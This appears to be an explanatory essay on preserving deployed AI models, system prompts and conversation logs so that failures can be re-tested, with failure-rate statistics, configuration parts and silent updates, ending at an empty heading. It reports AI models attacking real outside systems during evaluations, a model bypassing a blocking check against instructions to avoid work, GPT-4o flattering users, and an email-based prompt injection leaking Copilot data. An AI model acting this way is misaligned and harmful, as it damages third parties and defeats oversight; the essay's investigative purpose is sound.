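# Preserving deployed AI models, system prompts and conversation logs so that failures can be re-tested

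## Why a past failure has to be tested on the system that was live

Re-testing an AI failure means running the system that failed many more times on the same input to find out how often it fails. This is possible only if somebody kept the system. Companies routinely update their AI models, withdraw old ones and delete records of past conversations, so a few months after a harmful answer, investigators may no longer be able to run the system that produced it. How much companies should keep, and for how long, is now a question for courts and regulators as well as engineers.

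Many runs are needed because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose their words partly at random. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers that define its behaviour. A copy of the weights saved at a given moment is called a model snapshot. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make less likely tokens more common. One unusual token early in an answer can change everything that follows, so the model may refuse a question in one run and give dangerous instructions in the next.

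Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users mostly never see, before every conversation. The system prompt can cause failures by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or web pages the system fetched and the user's latest message make up the context, which is everything the model received before it produced a particular output. The configuration is everything besides the user's input that can affect the output, including the system prompt, the weights, the temperature, the filters and the serving software. A conversation log is the stored record of inputs and outputs, with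 accompanying data such as the time and the model version. These may be held by the provider, which develops or supplies the AI system, or by the deployer, which uses it in its own product or work, and one firm may be both.

### A lucky transcript

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned in 2026 how little it could conclude from a single transcript. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described how models under test had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had set them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. One of them, an internal research model, compromised a real company's application, then concluded in its written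 reasoning that the target was real and stopped. Two older models had carried on despite similar signs. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but said the pattern was consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, for which it had re-run the models from points partway through the transcripts. The research model kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now wrote that the model's original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

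The first transcript was accurate, but it was a single sample from a system whose range of responses nobody had yet measured. A transcript of a failure has the same weakness. It proves that the failure was possible on that system, but it is a poor guide to whether the failure would recur in half of all runs or in one run out of a million, especially because investigators rarely find failures by picking conversations at random. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs for that kind of problem.

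### Measuring the failure rate

What investigators want is the failure rate: the probability that a given configuration, given a stated context, produces a stated kind of failure. In symbols it is

p(F | c, x)

where F is the failure, c the configuration, x the context, and the bar means "given". F needs a definition sharp enough for two graders to apply it alike. "Bad medical advice" and "a dose above the labelled maximum" can yield quite different rates from the same pile of answers. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses a narrower version of the same quantity, the failure probability for a given model, prompt and temperature, and treats each run as an independent trial, like the toss of a weighted coin.

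Suppose investigators restore a system, give it the context from the incident 200 times and count 3 failures. Their estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%. Another 200 runs might easily produce 1 failure or 5, so the estimate needs a margin. The usual textbook margin, which relies on the bell curve, runs here from about −0.2% to 3.2%, and a failure rate below zero is nonsense. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents a further defect of such intervals in small tests: with 100 data points, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which collects the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

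(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 3 of 200 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% to 4.3%. The range is wide, but it excludes rates as high as one in ten or as low as one in 10,000.

A test with no failures also needs a margin of error. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be about 5% (0.99^300), so a clean result is still consistent with a rate near 1%. For a service that handles the same context 100,000 times a year, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of questions that models almost never get wrong, reports an upper limit of about 5 in a million, rather than zero, where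 a model produced no failures.

Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature zero. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared models' responses to the same prompts across five random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random draw. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal under one seed and compliance under another. At temperature 1.0, the share was 12% to 24%. The paper attributes the variation at zero partly to tiny differences in the arithmetic of graphics processors and partly to the automated judge, which by itself accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 flips. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater ran each safety prompt 100 times at each temperature and found failure rates of 5.5% at zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These rates are averages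 over many prompts, and some of the 5.5% may come from prompts that fail every time, so the seed experiment is better evidence that responses still vary by chance at temperature zero.

The coin-toss model is a simplification. Broadwater points out that repeated outputs may be correlated, for example because of temporary conditions on the servers, which would make the calculated margins of error too narrow. Spreading the runs over different days and machines would help.

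The context matters as much as the configuration. In one experiment, Anthropic took the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came last in the context, in 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it, and in none when there was no reminder. Small details can also matter in simpler tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, failures on templated questions were spread about evenly across the names, drinks and places used to fill the templates, but clustered at a few values of certain numbers. An investigator who reconstructs a conversation roughly from memory may therefore measure the rate of a different failure.

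### What investigators do with the rate

The first use of re-testing is to tell a rare fluke from a regular defect. For Broadwater, the practical question is how often a failure occurs under realistic use, since almost any failure is possible. A company might reasonably add a filter to address a one-in-a-million lapse but withdraw the product over a one-in-five lapse, although the severity of the harm also matters.

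How often a failure occurs also helps to explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, includes the prevalence of a bad action among the important evidence to gather afterwards. The post describes a test in which researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to a software library whose many existing errors blocked the work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. That share fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. A single transcript would have fitted either a misread instruction or an attempt to avoid a large job, but the researchers took the falling rate as a sign that the model was avoiding the job and had not misread the instruction.

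A company also needs the original system's failure rate as a baseline for judging whether a fix worked. Suppose the company rewrites the prompt for the system with a true failure rate of 1.5%. Even if the rewrite achieved nothing, there would be a 47% chance that 50 test runs were all clean, and about a 5% chance that 200 were. Without the original rate, the company can't work out how many runs it needs. Ezell and colleagues make a related point about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but in their view outside investigators would need detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the records of system changes to judge whether the patch was adequate and how much risk remained.

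In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then asked that outside investigators of serious incidents be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and read complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own investigation of the attack did not have all of this access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they had six days on OpenAI's premises but could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from accessing it.

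### The argument for preservation

The case for keeping failed systems rests on five premises:

1. A failure rate belongs to a particular configuration and a particular context.
2. Configurations change, often without notice.
3. Testing a different configuration can mislead investigators about the one that failed.
4. Keeping the original configuration and context, well enough to run them again, is feasible.
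5. The benefit of keeping them outweighs the cost to privacy and the other costs.

If all five are true, companies should preserve what they deploy, at least for a time. Each could be false or only partly true, and the following sections test them.

The experiments on seeds, temperature and reminders already support the first premise well. For the second, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a hosted model's public name refers to a bundle of components, which the provider changes on its own schedule and often without changing the name, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. They conclude that if a repeated test gives a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, the method may differ, or the system may have changed, and nobody outside the provider can tell which.

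Testing a newer model in place of the one that failed can be misleading. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access only to the newer models would have badly underestimated the defect in the one that did the damage. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since another language model did much of the grading and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. The old system is needed to find out what went wrong at the time and to judge whether the replacement is any better, but anyone checking whether today's product is safe should test today's product.

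Whether a failure can be re-tested is less certain, especially for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers and command lines. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that re-testing an agent requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, and that even these may not be enough if the model interacted with live outside services. Another model can simulate those services, as one did in some of Anthropic's re-runs, but Anthropic acknowledges that simulated responses do not perfectly reproduce the original environment. It adds that a re-run started partway through a transcript may simply continue misbehaviour already under way.

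The fifth premise is partly a value judgement, and it is harder to satisfy because failures can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, so preservation that began on discovery would have started seven months late. To be useful, preservation has to cover systems and conversations that nobody yet suspects, and nearly all of those conversations will belong to people who had nothing to do with any failure.

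## What counts as the same system

A company that wants to preserve a system first has to decide what belongs to it. Changes to other parts of the configuration can raise or lower the failure rate even when the weights don't change, although people usually call the whole system "the model". The first premise of the argument for preservation, that a failure rate belongs to a particular configuration, therefore covers many components, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

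### The parts of a configuration

Further training changes a model's weights, and therefore the probability of every token it might write. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, was such a change. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes that each seemed beneficial alone might have combined to cause the flattery.

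Companies can also store the same weights more or less precisely. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 16, a form of compression called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly alters its calculations. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that the effect on safety behaviour varied between models. A 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests less often than the 16-bit original, while a 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than its original. On harmless requests written to look like attempts to trick the model, the compressed Llama refused more and another compressed Qwen model refused less. An investigator who has only a compressed copy therefore can't apply a standard correction for the compression. These models are small, and the effect may be different in the much larger ones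 behind commercial chatbots.

The serving software and hardware matter too. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies offer the same one, and researchers can compare the results. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The paper attributes the gap to faster versions that calculate at reduced precision. Hosts also set different limits on context length, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). With a lower limit, the model may no longer receive the early turns of a long conversation.

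Sampling settings include the temperature and, on many services, a threshold called top-p. With top-p at 0.99, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 99%, and never draws the others. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical values. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with a token that has a probability of 0.5%, and the tokens ranked above it total 99.2%. The software would draw that token about once in 200 runs with top-p at 0.999, but never with top-p at 0.99. An investigator who restored everything except this setting could run the system thousands of times without seeing the failure.

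A single line of the system prompt can measurably change a model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction had caused a 3% drop for two different models.

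For agents, the configuration also includes the tools and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up past orders before it advises a customer. When the order system limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead, so its failure rate depends partly on how busy another system is. They also describe a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because it never receives all the error messages.

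The documents an AI system retrieves can change even when nobody changes the system. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it had none. According to xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on a blog, the search returned a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The same configuration could not have failed in that way before the meme spread.

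Some chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier research in which real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions gave different responses to identical prompts than the models did without stored history. A failure that occurred in one person's account may be rare or absent in a new one.

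Safety filters, which are often separate programs from the model, block some requests or answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of runs and the filter stops 95% of those answers, users receive one in 0.1% of runs. Testing the model without its filter would overstate the service's failure rate twentyfold, while testing it with a filter improved since the incident would understate the rate.

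Finally, a provider may route requests for one model name to different models or servers, and may give different users different versions as part of an experiment. Experiments can mislead the provider's own staff. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce at first, and its engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

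Some of these parts, such as the system prompt and the retrieved documents, also belong to the context. An investigator needs both the text and the software that put it there. The saved text of a web page is enough to reproduce the answer that followed from it, but the investigator needs the search tool to measure how often the system would have fetched that page.

### What a name refers to

Outsiders rarely see any of this. They see a name such as "GPT-4o" or "Grok", and they attach whatever they learn about the system to that name. Ristea and Mavroudis offer a vocabulary for saying when this works. They define a resolution as a mapping from names to configurations:

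r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

Here I is the set of names, S is the set of possible configurations, and ⊥ means that a name resolves to nothing. When a programmer requests version 1.4.2 of a program from a package registry (a public library of software), the registry resolves the version number to a specific file. In 2016 the package left-pad disappeared from the registry npm. Its name then resolved to nothing, and thousands of attempts to build other software failed.

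Referential stability means that a name keeps leading to the same configuration over a stated range of times, places and users. Ristea and Mavroudis call this range a context, which is unrelated to the context that a model reads. Formally, a resolution r is stable for a name i over a range C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. In Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch name is stable only for short periods because it moves to a newer version whenever somebody adds one. A commit hash, which Git computes from the content, always refers to the same version. The names of hosted models are more like branch names, and even OpenAI's dated names came with dozens of different backend labels in two months of measurements.

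A claim about a system is bound if the name it uses identifies a configuration and keeps identifying the same one over the range in which people will rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise. "Version 1.4.2 of this program crashes on empty files" is bound, because anyone can fetch version 1.4.2 and try it. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. That claim was unbound because, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. An unbound claim may well be true, but nobody can return to the system it described, so nobody can measure the failure or establish that a later version has stopped producing it. A log that identifies the system behind an AI failure only by product name has the same defect.

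Under these definitions, a name is unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they leave open which differences are material. If every software patch counts, no large service is stable for long, and almost every claim about one is unbound. But if only new weights count, the definitions miss most of the parts just described. Two incidents from 2025 suggest that at least the narrower reading is untenable.

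### Grok's prompt and Claude's servers

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, which caused the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" that day in answers to questions about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of reply after sharing a photograph from a dog show and asking "is this true?" Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had written the response into the system. xAI then confirmed that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025).

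By Thursday the replies appeared to have stopped. For ordinary questions, the rate of this failure seems to have gone from practically zero to something high and back again in less than two days, while the system kept the same name. Nobody measured the rate, and people were more likely to share the strange answers than the normal ones, so the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate. Anyone who re-tested the dog photograph with a perfect copy of Grok's weights and Thursday's prompt would probably have found nothing wrong.

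xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That turned out to be an unreliable record. On 7 July an update elsewhere in the software brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI quoted some of the wording that it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. That wording was missing from the published history of prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Investigators need the full text that the model received at the time, which may differ from the text that the company published or meant to send.

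Between August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to its infrastructure. The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

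The share of misrouted requests also depended on how they reached the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to Claude, and stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. Anyone trying to reproduce a customer's complaint through Vertex AI would almost certainly have concluded that Sonnet 4 was working properly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That figure is higher than 16% because it counts people, who send many messages each, and because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

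These figures describe exposure to a fault, not failure rates, because a misrouted request could still get a good answer. Anthropic says its regular tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The second bug, a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely. Combined with a flaw in a shortcut for finding the top-ranked tokens, this sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The bug's appearance also depended on whether engineers had switched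 on their debugging tools, so investigating it could change the configuration they were trying to test. Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there.

A complete archive of Claude's weights from August 2025, run on healthy servers, would reproduce none of the failures Anthropic reported that September, because the bugs were in its infrastructure. Anthropic needed time to work out which of its systems had been affected. Its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September and added another model to the second on 12 September. The postmortem of 17 September described three bugs. The work was difficult partly because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and has to check every infrastructure change on each, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance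 Issues* (2025) observes.

### The chat app and the developer interface

The same model name can refer to two quite different configurations on the same day, depending on whether the model is used through a chat app or through the API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. The app adds its own system prompt, stored facts about the user, tools and default settings, whereas an API request may come with no system prompt. Most people use a chat app, but researchers usually test models through the API because large experiments are cheaper and easier to run there. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users' delusions, argues that such tests give too little insight into what people encounter in actual conversations.

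*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the app and the API. The models tended to score lower on hostility and aggression through the API. Seven models is a small sample, and questionnaire answers are a weak guide to behaviour in real conversations. But the result is a reason not to assume that an API test will show behaviour at least as bad as the app's, even though the company controls more of the app.

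The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 all arose in the app. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it answers, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and the prompt line about word limits was in place from 16 to 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a test through the API with ordinary settings would not have detected these problems.

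Yet Claude Code works by sending requests to that API. Each request included the reasoning level as a setting, along with the mistaken instruction to drop the earlier reasoning. An investigator with an exact record of what the app sent could therefore have reproduced much of the problem through the API. But entering only the user's question into the API would not be a test of the app.

### When a router splits the traffic

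Routing makes the largest errors possible, because one name can stand for two models at the same moment. Suppose a router sends 80% of requests to a model that fails 0.1% of the time and 20% to a model that fails 10% of the time. The failure rate of the service is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.08% + 2% = 2.08%

An investigator who restores only the first model, perhaps because it handles most of the traffic and carries the product's name, will find a failure rate of 0.1%, about a twentieth of the true rate. The investigator would then have an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 200 runs, compared with about 1.5% on the full service.

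Of every 2.08 failures, 2 come from the second model, so there is about a 96% chance that a randomly chosen failure came from that model. If the log records which model answered, the investigator doesn't have to guess. Testing the second model alone gives a failure rate of 10%, which is correct for the requests that reach it but not for the service as a whole.

Some routers choose a model based on the request rather than at random. If this one sent every question about medicines to the second model, the failure rate for those questions would be 10%, regardless of the 80/20 split. To re-test such a service, somebody has to preserve both models and the router's rules, or at least a record of which model received each request.

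Sticky routing, which keeps each conversation on one model, changes which users experience failures. Suppose each conversation has ten messages, and each message can fail independently. If the router chooses a model afresh for each message, about 19% of conversations contain at least one failure. With sticky routing, the figure falls to about 14%, but the failures are concentrated in conversations on the second model, 65% of which contain at least one failure, compared with 1% on the first. The average failure rate per message is 2.08% under both kinds of routing, which is a poor description of what either group of users experiences under sticky routing.

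### A working standard

A shared name is clearly too weak a test of sameness, and a match in every part is too strict, since large services change constantly and most of the changes probably have no bearing on any given failure. The purpose of re-testing suggests something in between. For an investigation, two configurations are the same if they produce the failure in question at the same rate in the relevant contexts. In symbols, configurations c₁ and c₂ are the same for a failure F and a set of contexts X if

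p(F | c₁, x) = p(F | c₂, x) for every x in X

The condition "for every x" means that matching only on average is not enough. A system that fails often on medical questions and never on legal ones could have the same overall failure rate as a system with the opposite pattern, but neither could replace the other. Measured rates also have margins of error, so in practice "the same" has to mean within a margin that the investigators chose beforehand.

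This standard gives "materially different" a definite meaning that depends on the failure being investigated. Anthropic's TPU servers before and after 25 August 2025 were different systems for somebody investigating stray Thai characters in English answers, but they may have been the same system for somebody investigating whether Claude would help write a phishing email. Only a test could establish that. The first premise holds with a similar qualification. Changes to most parts of a configuration have demonstrably altered some failure rate in some context, but no evidence suggests that every change alters every rate.

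To apply the standard, investigators must compare the substitute's failure rate with the original's, but if they already knew the original's rate, they would have little need for the substitute. Once the original is gone, they have to argue that the same weights, prompt, settings and servers should produce the same behaviour. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of which configuration produced an answer, could strengthen that argument. Testing the parts one at a time is less reliable, because parts can cause harm in combination, as the training changes to GPT-4o may have done. A company also can't use the standard to decide which parts of a live system are safe to discard, because nobody knows before an incident which failure will matter.

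## Silent updates and how outsiders detect them

The second premise of the argument for preservation is that companies change their systems' configurations, often without notice. The incidents at xAI and Anthropic prove that this happens, but not how often it happens or whether customers can avoid it by choosing the right model name.

### What a model name promises

Developers who use a model through an API can often request it by either a dated name or an alias. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a particular snapshot, and the provider says it will continue to do so. An alias, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. In January 2026 OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, for a voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers who needed the old snapshot could still request it by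 its dated name.

OpenAI announced that move, but it can be hard to find out later when an alias changed. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply was a table compiled by a user, which listed the snapshot each alias pointed to but not the dates of the changes.

A model name without a date can be an alias or a permanent name for one snapshot. Anthropic's older aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. From the 4.6 generation onwards, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 belongs permanently to one snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* adds that the weights behind a name stay fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling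 logic can change. If a stable name starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change in this infrastructure the most likely cause. OpenAI makes such changes too. In March 2026 it fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, and kept the name. Anyone who used that name in April to re-test a photograph the model had misread in its first week would have tested a different system.

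Chat products usually don't show users which version of a model they are using. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI publishes release notes, but they can be uninformative. In August 2024 it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, and that describing exactly how the responses differed was still a research problem. Some changes are accidental. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings and unintentionally shortened it at a third, a mistake it corrected on 4 February. A single conversation can also involve several models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on its successors.

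Developers could try the chat version of GPT-4o through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI listed no dated snapshots under that name. In *Feature Request*, another forum post, a user asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model. The user didn't mind OpenAI keeping the system prompt secret, as long as the model's behaviour didn't change after researchers had published their results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

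OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The release notes mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". But the new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

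The cause lay in how OpenAI trains a chat model after its initial training on text. The model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

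Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

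Over the next two days OpenAI watched its internal measurements and users' reactions, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday, The Decoder (2025) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

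Between that Thursday and the following Tuesday, the name GPT-4o covered at least three configurations: the previous version, the new version with its original system prompt, and the new version with Sunday's prompt. While OpenAI was releasing and then withdrawing the update, users had different configurations at the same time. A conversation log with only a model name and a date would therefore not have identified which configuration produced it.

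It is also unclear how much of the problem began with this update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March, when Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The emails don't prove that the earlier versions were equally sycophantic. To measure how much the April update raised the failure rate, an investigator would have to run both the April version and its predecessors.

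Outsiders probably could not run the April version after its withdrawal. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March, it also offered the new version to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to give it a dated name within weeks. Its note on the April update doesn't mention developer access, and the dated GPT-4o names in OpenAI's API documentation are from 2024. If developers did get the April version through the alias, they would have lost it once the alias pointed to another version. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions a way for outsiders to test the withdrawn version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

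OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes contained too little information, and it promised to do better. The change was still fairly easy to detect, since ordinary users noticed it within a weekend. An update that made a rare but dangerous answer three times as common might have gone unnoticed.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Two years earlier, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had tried to measure such changes by putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). In the first edition of the paper, the March version identified 97.6% of a set of prime numbers as prime, and the June version only 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

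Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that every number in the test was prime. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". On a test made up only of primes, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering "composite" scores zero, and neither requires any arithmetic. The programming score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour (what it did in response to a given prompt) had changed, but that this was not evidence that its capability (what it could do with a suitable prompt) had declined.

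Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with composite numbers included, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version's weaker response to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, again a change in behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction makes the finding more relevant to re-testing, because a failure rate measures behaviour. If a chatbot can still give the right dose of a medicine but now usually gives the wrong one, its failure rate has changed.

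The study measured how much a customer could be affected by an alias that moved from one model version to the other. It did not catch OpenAI making a secret change, since the two versions had different dated names and OpenAI presented them as different.

### OpenAI's backend labels

OpenAI's API can return a short code called system_fingerprint with an answer, to identify the backend configuration that produced it. This gives developers a clue to changes behind a fixed model name. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. In each round, they sent the same request 100 times from one account in the United States, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the codes had to come from OpenAI's side.

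| Name requested | Share of answers with the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The dated versions had somewhat fewer fingerprints than the aliases, but none was close to having just one. A researcher who noted the fingerprint of a failed answer could wait a long time for it to appear again.

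A new fingerprint may reflect different hardware, a new release of the serving software or some other setting rather than new weights, and OpenAI doesn't publish what determines it. If every fingerprint stood for a new set of weights, OpenAI would have run 223 models under the name gpt-4.1 in two months, which is hard to believe. Fingerprints still carry some information about the snapshot, however. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it points to according to OpenAI's documentation, while the May and November 2024 versions of gpt-4o shared none with any other name.

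The measurements therefore support a narrow version of the second premise, that the configuration behind a dated model name varies all the time, in ways that may or may not affect any failure rate. Outsiders are also losing this clue, because OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API.

### Comparing samples of output

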